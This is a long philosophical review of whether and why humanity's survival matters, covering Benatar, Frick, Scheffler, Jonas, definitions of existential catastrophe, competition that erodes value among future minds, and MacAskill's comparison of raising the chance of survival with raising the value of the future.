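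Mogensen replies by comparing two lives. The first contains mild pleasure worth 1 in each half and no pain, and Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second contains happiness worth 5 in the first half and pain worth −1 in the second half. It seems better than the first life, because the happiness more than makes up for the pain. But then it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that pain is ever worth accepting for greater happiness, even the discomfort of climbing a hill for the view.

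Benatar also argues that people's lives are much worse than they think, because they forget bad experiences and get used to hardship. He may be right that people overrate their lives. In international surveys that Mogensen cites, about 84% of people said they were very happy or quite happy, and the true figure could well be lower. But people could overrate their lives without most lives being worse than nothing.

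### Frick on humanity's final value

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) gives a different reason for wanting humanity to last, arguing that humanity has final value and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he bases this value on human capacities, including rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to create and appreciate art.

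Frick's view explains a common preference that the welfare aggregation view does not. Suppose ten trillion people could either all live at the same time and then die out, or live one generation after another for a million years. If their lives would be equally good, total welfare is the same, but most people would prefer the longer history. Frick points out that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. Someone who loves a painting wants it to last, but need not want a second copy.

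Finneron-Burns objects to Frick that humanity, unlike a painting, can't last without new members. If respecting the value of humans does not require us to create more of them, it seems to allow extinction. Her own comparison with a forest suggests a reply. Someone who wants a forest to last has to plant trees, but doesn't need to want more forests. Similarly, Frick values humanity as a continuing whole, and it needs births to continue. As Finneron-Burns points out, this still leaves open how many people the whole needs.

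One may also doubt that humanity deserves this kind of protection. In 1989 the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that anyone who wants to preserve valuable things for their own sake may also want to preserve species and ecosystems, which humans are destroying. These points count against an entirely admiring view of humanity. But Nozick's verdict also covers people who had no part in the crime, including its victims, and the capacities that Frick values also allow people to recognise it as a crime.

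Greedy neutrality is a harder problem for Frick, who wants to explain why humanity should survive without claiming that happy people make the world better. If adding good lives can cancel out other benefits, it might also cancel out the final value of humanity. He could avoid the problem by accepting that good lives improve the world, but then extinction would be bad even if humanity had no final value.

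### Scheffler on the chain of generations

Samuel Scheffler argues from what people already care about. He asks us to imagine that we will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after we die. He thinks most of us would lose interest in many of our activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

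Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that our existing values already give us reasons to want the chain of generations to continue. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out four kinds in a review of the book:

- **Interest**: Much of what we do would have less value if humanity were about to end.
- **Love**: Many people love humanity, and would grieve at its destruction.
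- **Valuation**: Things we value, such as friendship, singing and jokes, would disappear with us.
- **Reciprocity**: Future people depend on us to exist, and the value of our activities depends on them.

Greaves objects that Scheffler mostly describes how people care without showing why they should. If someone asks "Why worry about future generations?" and the answer is that people love humanity, they can still ask why anyone should love it. She thinks the best answer is that future people's lives matter, which is the broadly utilitarian view Scheffler wanted an alternative to. In another review, *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) suspect that his reasons are fairly trivial compared with moral ones. For example, rich people might have reasons of their own to want world poverty to end, but the harm it does to the poor is a much better reason.

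Scheffler could reply that love doesn't usually need an impartial justification. A mother wants her child to live without working out whether the world would be better for it. This seems right, but the reply applies only to people already attached to humanity. For anyone else, Scheffler offers reasons based on the value of humanity itself, which Meijers and Wolters describe as weaker.

### Jonas on genuine human life

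The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that new technology had created a new duty to act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. According to Torres, Jonas thought that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, so morality would disappear from the physical world if humans did. He thought humanity must continue whether or not its record shows that it deserves to, so he would not have accepted Nozick's conclusion.

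Jonas argues that because only humans can be moral, there must always be humans. Someone could accept the premise and reject the conclusion. If nobody existed, no duty would go unfulfilled, because nobody would have one. Jonas therefore has to assume that a universe with moral agents is better than one without them, which many people find plausible but which his argument does not prove.

### How good the future has to be

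All three philosophers attach a condition to the value of survival, but the conditions differ in strength. Frick says that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on". Flourishing sounds like a demanding condition, but the only case in which he clearly says the reason would give way is when lives are not worth living. According to Fanciullo, Frick thinks such lives would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason. If they outweigh it, survival in a miserable world still has some value, though not enough, whereas if they cancel it, survival there has none.

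Scheffler wants the generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing", which seems to require more than lives barely worth living. But he doesn't say exactly what those conditions are, and people can live badly even in good conditions.

Jonas's condition concerns character. He thought we should protect future people's ability to be truly human more than their happiness. A population kept happy and obedient by drugs would not meet this condition, but hungry and unhappy people who still argued about right and wrong would.

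### How much final value is worth

Fanciullo argues that people who accept this kind of additional value cannot explain how much of it there is. His example involves an endless future, but a future of 1,000 people is simpler. Suppose each life is worth either 1 or −1. If all are worth 1, survival is clearly better than extinction. If all are worth −1, Frick and Scheffler would presumably say extinction is better.

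If the lives then change from good to bad one at a time, the total is zero at 500 of each and −2 at 499 good lives and 501 bad ones. If survival is worse than extinction at −2, humanity's final value is less than 2, which is only the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one. If survival is still better, it must become worse at some later point. A final value of 200 would put that point at 400 good lives and 600 bad ones, but why 200 rather than 20 or 600?

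One answer is that the two kinds of value can't be compared precisely. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet they were not exactly equal, since one more good paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Survival and extinction might be related in this way when good and bad lives are nearly balanced. Fanciullo replies that this doesn't remove the problem, because there must still be a point where the comparison stops being imprecise and extinction becomes clearly better.

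Fanciullo accepts that he has not shown final value to be an illusion. There may be a correct weight that nobody knows. The same difficulty arises whenever two different things matter. Nobody can say exactly how much inconvenience justifies breaking a promise, but promises still matter. The welfare aggregation view is also less precise than it looks, because it relies on an exact line between lives worth living and lives that are not, and on exact trade-offs between pleasure and pain. Fanciullo's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the weight of final value, but a weaker reason to think it has no weight.

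### Whether a later end is better

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman questions whether it matters how long humanity lasts. Humanity will die out sooner or later, and he argues that it is hard to explain, from an impartial and timeless point of view, why later would be better. Few people think the world would be better if it contained more people at once, and he asks why it would be better to have more people spread over time. He thinks the real reasons to avoid extinction belong to particular generations, who do not want to suffer and who care about their children.

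Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

People who accept the welfare aggregation view would reply to Lenman that more good lives are better whenever they happen. Frick can reply without assuming that larger populations are better. Wanting something to last is different from wanting more of it, so someone can care how long humanity survives without caring how many people live. This reply shows that the preference for a longer history is consistent, but not that everybody ought to share it.

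Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks instead whether causing or allowing extinction would be wrong. She uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause suffering or death to people already alive, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualism counts only the harms to existing people, so an extinction that harmed nobody against their will would not be wrong.

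This conclusion seems right as an account of what people owe one another, since people who never exist have no complaint. But something can be bad without wronging anybody. If lightning destroyed the last copy of a great symphony, the world would lose something valuable, though nobody would have acted wrongly. Finneron-Burns's argument is therefore compatible with Frick's claim that humanity is worth preserving.

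### Four test cases

The table compares the main views on four imaginary futures. In the first, humanity lasts indefinitely but all lives are worse than nothing. In the second, everyone freely chooses not to have children, although their descendants would have lived well. In the third, successors who have better lives replace human beings. In the fourth, a small, stable population lives well but achieves nothing new. No writer discusses all four, so some of the verdicts are inferences.

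| View | Endless bad lives | Free choice of no children | Better-off successors | Good lives without new achievements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare aggregation | Worse than extinction | A great loss | An improvement | Better than extinction |
| Procreation asymmetry | Worse than extinction | No loss | No better or worse | No better or worse than extinction |
| Benatar | Worse than extinction | An improvement | Better if neither existed | Worse than extinction |
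| Frick | Probably worse than extinction | A loss | Probably a loss | Better than extinction |
| Scheffler | Probably worse than extinction | A loss | A loss if they abandon what people value | Better than extinction |
| Jonas | Humanity should continue if people can still act responsibly | A breach of duty | Acceptable at most if they can act responsibly | Humanity should continue |
| Contractualism | Wrong to create such lives | Not wrong | Not wrong if it harms nobody | No duty to continue or stop |
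| Achievement matters most | Depends on what people achieve | A loss | An improvement if they achieve more | Little or no value |

Of the three defenders of humanity's survival, only Jonas might want humanity to continue in endless misery. He thought people had to keep open the possibility of a better life, but that reason is much weaker if lives will never improve.

Philosophers are more evenly divided about a case in which everyone chooses not to have children. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". According to Torres, Jan Narveson thinks it would not be bad at all. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that it would wrong past people who made sacrifices for future generations. Sidgwick may be right that it would be a loss but wrong to call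 it a crime, because forcing people to have children would itself be a serious wrong. Since the welfare aggregation view and Frick's view both imply a loss, this case doesn't help us choose between them.

If better-off successors replaced humans, good lives would continue without human survival. Finneron-Burns reports Derek Shiller's argument that, if artificial beings would have significantly better lives than humans, people should engineer their own extinction to make room for them. She disagrees, and thinks it matters to us that human beings are the ones who reason, create and flourish. G. A. Cohen, who defended conservatism, similarly thought that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. Much may depend on how the change happens. If people changed over thousands of years, and each generation approved of the changes, what they valued might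 survive even if their species did not. Mogensen suggests that someone who cares most about good values could use roughly this test to decide who counts as human.

A future of good lives without new achievements is a problem for people who care most about the arts and sciences. In *Unfinished Business*, Mogensen develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that an early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. If that were the only reason for humanity to continue, it would disappear once the business was finished or abandoned. Mogensen also discusses Thomas Hurka's suggestion that we should average achievements rather than add them up. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films after *Apocalypse Now* (1979), and humanity's history might likewise be better if it ended before a long decline. But even someone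 who thinks Coppola should have stopped directing then wouldn't say he should have died. A lack of new masterpieces likewise seems a poor reason for humanity to end if people are living well.

### Sufficient, necessary or irrelevant

If Wilson is right that the survival of the human gene pool is a cardinal value, persistence alone is enough to give human survival value. For Jonas, persistence is enough as long as people can still act responsibly. For Frick and Scheffler, humanity's persistence is necessary for the value they describe, but people's lives must also be good enough. The welfare aggregation view requires only that some beings, human or not, continue to have good lives. According to the procreation asymmetry, humanity's persistence has no value of its own, and Lenman reaches much the same conclusion from an impartial point of view. Benatar thinks persistence makes things worse.

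The four cases support a limited version of Frick's view. Humanity's persistence may well have some value of its own, since many people would regret seeing humanity replaced, even by beings with better lives. But that value can't justify an endless future of misery, and nobody has found a convincing way to say how much suffering it could outweigh.

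## Which futures count as existential catastrophes

If an endless future of misery could be worse than extinction, some of the worst things that could happen to humanity would leave people alive. The term "existential catastrophe" covers such futures as well as extinction, but writers disagree about which futures qualify.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition instead covers risks that threaten the premature extinction of such life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". Under this definition, extinction need not count as premature if it comes after intelligent life has achieved what it could. Adding "desirable" also makes explicit that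 applying the definition requires judging which developments are worth having.

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole set of futures open to humanity. Once humanity has made itself safe, he wants people to decide which of these futures are best in a "Long Reflection". He divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and permanent dystopia.

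*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) discusses these definitions together with a third, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 if civilisation continues and nothing if it ends, and the chance that it continues is 50%. A war then cuts that chance to 10%. Expected value falls from 50 to 10, a loss of 80%, so the war counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition even if the survivors rebuild. Under Bostrom's definitions, it counts only if they never rebuild.

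### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes by what happens to "technological maturity", his term for the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens | Can humans persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stops advancing | Yes |
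| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is bad and impossible to put right | Yes, though machines might replace them |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | Yes, though they might also die out |

Three of the four classes therefore allow *Homo sapiens* to persist, and in permanent stagnation some form of humanity always survives. Anyone who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction will misunderstand estimates of the risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction.

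### Whether "potential" assumes technological growth

Cremer and Kemp's main objection concerns the second class. They describe a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this future and extinction in a nuclear war next year as existential catastrophes. They think few people would accept this classification, and that it follows from an ideal of technological growth that only a small minority shares.

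The size of the shortfall depends on the ideal. If eight billion people at a time live for 75 years each, about 10¹⁷ people will live over a billion years. That is ten times a low estimate by Jason Matheney, which Cremer and Kemp cite, of how many people could live if humanity stays on Earth. The future Cremer and Kemp describe looks tiny only compared with Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ happy simulated beings, which assumes that our descendants settle much of the universe and run minds on computers.

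Ord's definition doesn't mention technology, but Cremer and Kemp think he relies on the same ideal when he applies it. He counts a permanent loss of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and they take such a loss to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture. They object that he doesn't explain why people need farming to fulfil their potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not think farming is necessary.

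One reply is that two futures can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad, just as a broken finger and a broken neck are both fractures. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a weaker one of Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because the rule treats all such catastrophes alike.

Another reply is that people need technology to survive for long. If foragers faced a natural extinction risk of one in a million a year, which is typical for a mammal species, their chance of lasting ten million years would be about 1 in 22,000. Lasting a billion years would be practically impossible. This gives anyone who values persistence a reason to want some technology, whatever they think of life in space. But it doesn't show that people need the highest feasible level. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid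 by hitting it, so a society that stopped at today's technology would have some protection from asteroids, which foragers lack.

Ord's idea of potential as a set of options suggests a third reply. People who choose a simple life keep those options as long as they can later change their minds. On this reading, stagnation is catastrophic because nobody can leave it. Bostrom's class does not distinguish between a simple life that people can leave and one they cannot. Adding that distinction seems to be an improvement, since the objection is then to losing the choice rather than to choosing a simple life.

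Cremer and Kemp argue that choosing which options to preserve already requires values. Nobody wants to preserve the option of a permanent dystopia, so people must have some idea of what is good before the Long Reflection starts. They acknowledge, however, that almost nobody would like to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good futures at once. This answers the objection for asteroids but not for slower technological progress, which some people see as a threat to humanity's potential and others as a way to protect it.

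Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of what should happen if humanity survives. This would make the probabilities easier to check, because people can agree on whether *Homo sapiens* has died out even if they disagree about ethics. But studying only extinction would leave out permanent tyranny. They suggest that researchers could begin to cover such futures with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

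### Six futures compared

The table shows how six futures fare on persistence, fitness and flourishing, and whether each would likely count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Neither author applies all three criteria, so many of the entries are inferences.

| Future | Persistence | Fitness | Flourishing | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing human persists | Zero for humans | None afterwards | Yes, if premature |
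| Lasting small-scale foraging | The species persists, but not civilisation | About one surviving child per parent | Disputed | Yes for Bostrom; for Ord, if nobody can leave it |
| Stable global tyranny | The species and the state persist | Depends on births and deaths, not freedom | Poor for most people | Yes, if permanent |
| Collapse followed by recovery | The species persists, and civilisation returns | Low in the collapse, high in the recovery | Terrible for some generations, then possibly good | No |
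| Expansion by beings without experience | Disputed | Very high for those beings | None, on most theories | Yes |
| Flourishing non-human successors | The species ends, but its lineage may continue | High for the successors, zero for *Homo sapiens* | High | Probably not |

Any judgement about whether foragers flourish depends partly on evidence about their lives and partly on how one adds those lives up. The mobile Agta were healthier than their settled neighbours, but in most known foraging societies a large share of children died before adulthood. A population of five million foragers with an average lifespan of 30 years would have about 167,000 births a year, or 167 billion in a million years, which is more people than have ever lived, by the usual estimates. Someone may think this future very good compared with extinction, but anyone who compares it with what civilisation might have achieved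 will call it a disaster.

A global tyranny might last longer than any tyranny so far. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no neighbours to show its rulers that a better way of life was possible. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. The lifespans of past states tell us little about how long it would last, because every one of those states had rivals. But both definitions require an existential catastrophe to be permanent, so a tyranny that lasted ten thousand years and then gave way to a free society would not count under either, although hundreds of generations would have lived under it.

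The same difficulty arises for a collapse followed by recovery. A disaster that killed 90% of people today would kill more than seven billion, but it would not be existential if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers who put existential risk first have given such disasters too little attention. Ord gives them some weight because a damaged civilisation might be less able to survive the next danger. The survivors of a collapse also could not tell at the time whether they were living through a recovery or the end.

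People can disagree about whether humanity persists through the beings without experience. If people made these beings and gradually became them, one could say that the human lineage continues, although the species doesn't. If people only built them, "descendant" is at best a metaphor. Someone who thinks that value requires experience would find the future no better in either case. In the last future, by contrast, the species ends but lives go well, so whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the value of successors.

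Fitness is the least useful criterion for telling good futures from bad ones. A free society and a tyranny with the same birth and death rates score equally on it, and the spread of beings that experience nothing scores very highly. This mismatch between fitness and value matters if competition determines which beings inherit the future.

### Competition that removes what people value

For most of history, people had little choice about whether to compete. Assadi uses the spread of farming as an example. Farmers were less healthy than foragers but outnumbered them, so they tended to win fights over land. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

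Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, since the descendants of early farmers include everyone who now lives a long and comfortable life. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it fell drastically short of what had been possible. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of artificial intelligence, calls that risk "value erosion".

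Modern life may make the danger look smaller than it is. In a 2009 essay, *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argued that ours is an unusual period because people are rich enough to hold beliefs and follow customs that don't help them survive. He summarises the essay in *dreamtime drift*, writing that our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence and behaved more adaptively than we do, and that our distant descendants will too.

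Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explains why the wealth might not last. The economy has outgrown the population only because people want few children and take years to raise them. If either changed, the population could again grow faster than the economy. Settling space would only delay this. If a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume of space it had reached would grow eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of its expansion, while a population that doubled every century would grow 1,024-fold.

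The argument that competition could erode value needs four premises:

1. Competition continues, and nobody is able to stop it or limit it.
2. Some competitors are willing to give up whatever doesn't help them win, and their successors are too.
3. Some of what makes life worth living costs more than it contributes to winning.
4. Conditions stay stable for long enough for small advantages to add up.

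If all four are true, the things that people value will become rare or disappear, while the population survives and perhaps grows enormously. This can happen even if the growth advantage is very small. Suppose 99% of a population spends a little time on music and friendship, while the other 1% only works and so grows 1% faster each generation. The workers will be half of the population after about 460 generations and 99% after about 920. With generations of 30 years, reaching 99% would take more than 27,000 years.

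### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom imagines a much faster version, in which people can make uploads, which are working copies of their minds on computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of them might double in days. At one generation a day, those 920 generations would take about two and a half years.

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads save effort by buying abilities from specialists. One upload stops doing arithmetic because it can rent a program that does it better. Then it rents a program for language, and finally one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only a rich and intricate economy of parts, none of which feels anything. Bostrom says this society would in a sense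 be uninhabited. He considers it worthless because no one in it is conscious, not because machines have replaced biological humans.

In his second scenario the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and art have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways for conscious, pleasure-loving agents to lose. They might die out, or they might survive without falling in number while their share of the population and its resources shrinks towards zero. He calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners use up resources that could have supported more good lives. Judged only by the survivors' lives, nothing has gone wrong. The outcome counts as catastrophic only when compared with what might have been, so it raises the same dispute as Cremer and Kemp's billion years of modest life.

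### Whether good things pay their way

The third premise is open to doubt, because evolution has already produced consciousness, friendship and music. Bostrom answers that this may have been luck, and that only creatures on planets where it happened are around to notice. Even if it was not luck, traits that helped our ancestors may not help under new conditions.

Some traits and behaviours that seem useless are useful as signals. A peacock's tail shows peahens that its owner is strong enough to carry it, and dancing or poetry may once have worked in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that the need to signal would preserve such activities among future minds, for three reasons. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might learn about its abilities more efficiently than by reading its poetry. And some displays are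 worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is less sure that extreme competition would leave nothing of value. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, he calls agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible "locusts". Even locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure and beauty, and he points out that agents who cooperate with the strong can still be cruel to the weak. He compares such a world to nature today, whose value people also disagree about.

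Consciousness is the most important case, but nobody knows enough about it to say whether an efficient mind could lack it. The third premise is therefore easier to defend for leisure and care for the weak, which plainly use resources, than for experience. This makes Bostrom's second scenario better supported than his first, though the future it describes is less completely empty.

### Copying the winners

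In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, published a reply called *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. In Assadi's summary, Shulman argues that people with good values can compete as hard as anyone in the short run, then act on their values once they are safe. If so, the most successful competitors need not be those who value only success, contrary to the second premise.

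Suppose three groups start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything because it wants only to grow, and it doubles its resources every century. The second spends half of each century's growth on good lives. The third wants good lives as much as the second does, but postpones them and reinvests everything.

| Group | Resources at the start | Resources after ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
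| Wants only to grow | 1 | 1,024 |
| Enjoys half of its growth at once | 1 | 58 |
| Waits to enjoy its growth | 1 | 1,024 |

The second group falls far behind, but the third group loses nothing by caring about good lives. If it can then defend what it holds, it can fill almost half of this world with good lives.

Humans need not do work themselves for their values to direct it. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. He thinks biological humans will eventually be unable to compete as workers with advanced artificial intelligence, but that human values might still direct the machines' work.

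Carlsmith calls the general idea that good agents can copy any winning strategy the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks it may fail in several ways:

- Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who copied them would have nothing left to use.
- The winning strategy might involve lying, exploitation or great suffering, which good agents would refuse to copy.
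- Good agents may have to protect biological humans, who are easy to harm.
- Agents who don't mind if their values change save the cost of preserving them.
- Agents who don't stop to reflect may simply act faster.

Waiting until it is safe to stop growing is also risky, because a group that expands like locusts for ten centuries may teach its children to value growth for its own sake, so that nobody wants to stop. Bostrom notes that good values last only if each generation passes them on intact, or if as many agents acquire them as lose them.

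Much also depends on whether defenders have the advantage. If a small force could hold a settled galaxy against any attacker, patient groups could keep what they had won. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about wars in space, and no evidence justifies a precise figure. Shulman's reply shows that caring about good lives need not be a large handicap, but it leaves open a small one, and in the earlier example a handicap of 1% was enough.

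### Ending the competition

The first premise fails if people can agree to stop competing, or to compete only in harmless ways. Carlsmith distinguishes arms races from competition with locusts. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so an agreement that each could trust would make both better off. He is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible. Locusts like the race, so a deal to slow down would not appeal to them, and others would have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful.

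Bostrom thinks this requires a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone enforced. It could tax agents that had given up everything but work and subsidise those that had not, so that living well became a winning strategy. A single country could not do this for long, because rivals without such taxes would outgrow it. He rejects trying to prevent dangerous agents from appearing at all. He argues that some people alive today would give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and that a society that banned all experiments to stop more such agents from arising would be undesirable in itself.

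Assadi thinks a singleton in the form of a world government is only one of three ways out. Independent groups might coordinate without one, as fishermen in Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. They divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place a day so that everybody got a turn at the best spots, and they enforced these rules themselves. The third way is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each group ignore the others. Distance protected some foragers on remote islands like this until farmers had ships that could reach them. The Moriori lost this protection in 1835.

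If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who puts each at 50% should accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming humanity doesn't go extinct first. To get below 1%, they would have to put each at about 22% or less, or be nearly certain of at least one way to avoid it. Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. Dismissing the possibility therefore takes a lot of confidence, but the formula only gives the chance of an unchosen future, which isn't necessarily a bad one.

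Preventing value erosion could cause a different catastrophe, because a government strong enough to control reproduction and growth everywhere could also become the stable global tyranny in the table. Bostrom admits that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, and Carlsmith compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. In *the past and future of good and evil*, Hanson objects that the values such a government would protect are not worth freezing, because they are already drifting in a maladaptive direction. People who think recent changes in values have mostly been improvements will not accept his reason, but they should also worry about freezing values that could still improve.

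Carlsmith concludes that, despite these risks, the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on locust-like agents. Assadi suggests that agreements between independent powers may be more promising than a world government. Which is right may depend on how fast competition works. If minds could copy themselves in a day, people would need rules in place before the first ones started to multiply. But if only biological humans compete, a 1% disadvantage would take tens of thousands of years to do its damage, which leaves plenty of time to look for a safer remedy than a single world power.

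## Whether to raise the chance of survival or the value of the future

People who want humanity's long-term future to go well can try to make survival more likely, or they can try to make the future better if humanity survives. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war mostly does the first. A reform that permanently ends the mistreatment of farmed animals mostly does the second. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, compares the two with a simple model:

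expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that humanity survives this century, and F is the value of the future if it does. He sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, so F is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that we should expect if we survive. F is what he means by "flourishing" as a technical term.

His illustrative figures are 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, which give the future an expected value of 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 0.5 and leaving S unchanged would increase the expected value to 0.4, a gain of 0.32. Even raising F to just 0.125 would add as much expected value as making survival certain.

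### What counts as surviving

In MacAskill's sense, humanity survives this century if nothing happens by 2100 that practically guarantees a nearly worthless future. This is different from *Homo sapiens* persisting. The definition comes from the *Supplement* (2025), which he wrote with Philip Trammell for the research organisation Forethought. A future is nearly worthless if its value differs from zero by no more than 0.1% of the value of a best feasible future. A best feasible future is one so good that we should give only a 1 in 10,000 chance to anything better.

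A species can therefore persist without surviving in this sense. For example, a superintelligent machine might take control of the world and keep some humans alive, as people do with giant pandas. If humans died out and another species later built a good civilisation, that would still count as survival, because MacAskill and Trammell count the value that any intelligent life from Earth creates.

If the best feasible future contains Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ happy beings, and value grows in proportion to their number, then Cremer and Kemp's billion years of sustainable life on Earth fall far below the 0.1% threshold and count as a failure to survive. Someone who thinks those billion years already contain most of what is worth having would count them as survival with a high F. Figures like 0.8 and 0.1 therefore mean little until we know which theory of value they are based on.

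### How the starting values change the ranking

The table shows how much value we would gain by making survival certain and how much by raising F to 1. The first four pairs of starting values come from MacAskill and Trammell, and the last covers a case where catastrophe is very likely.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a best feasible future | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
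| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

There is more to gain from raising whichever is lower, the chance of survival or the value of the future if humanity survives. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that his argument for prioritizing flourishing fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adds that improving the chance of survival also has more to gain if a near-best future is very likely once humanity survives.

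In August 2025 MacAskill quoted three risk estimates. The forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction at about 4%, a survey of forecasters with excellent records put it at 1%, and Ord put the risk of any existential catastrophe this century at 16%. These figures are now dated, and the first two leave out catastrophes that people survive, so those two give only an upper limit on S. If F is 0.1 and we still treat each figure as the whole risk, achieving the best feasible future would add more value than making survival certain under all three estimates, by factors of 216, 891 and 47 respectively.

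F is much harder to estimate, because it depends on a view about what makes a future good as well as on a prediction.

### How far effort moves each factor

Nobody can make survival certain or guarantee a best feasible future, so the practical choice depends on how much a given effort would change each factor. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, and raising F by one point adds 0.008. Work on survival is therefore better if the same effort would raise S more than eight times as much as F. For example, if a billion dollars could raise S by one point or F by a tenth of a point, spending it on survival would add 0.001 and spending it on flourishing would add 0.0008.

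MacAskill and Trammell think people neglect flourishing more than survival, because most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while hardly anyone feels a similar desire to see distant star systems put to good use. The US government values safety measures at about $10 million for each life they save. By that standard, removing a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the country is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. Governments spend far less than that on such risks, but clear evidence of danger might lead people to act on their desire for safety.

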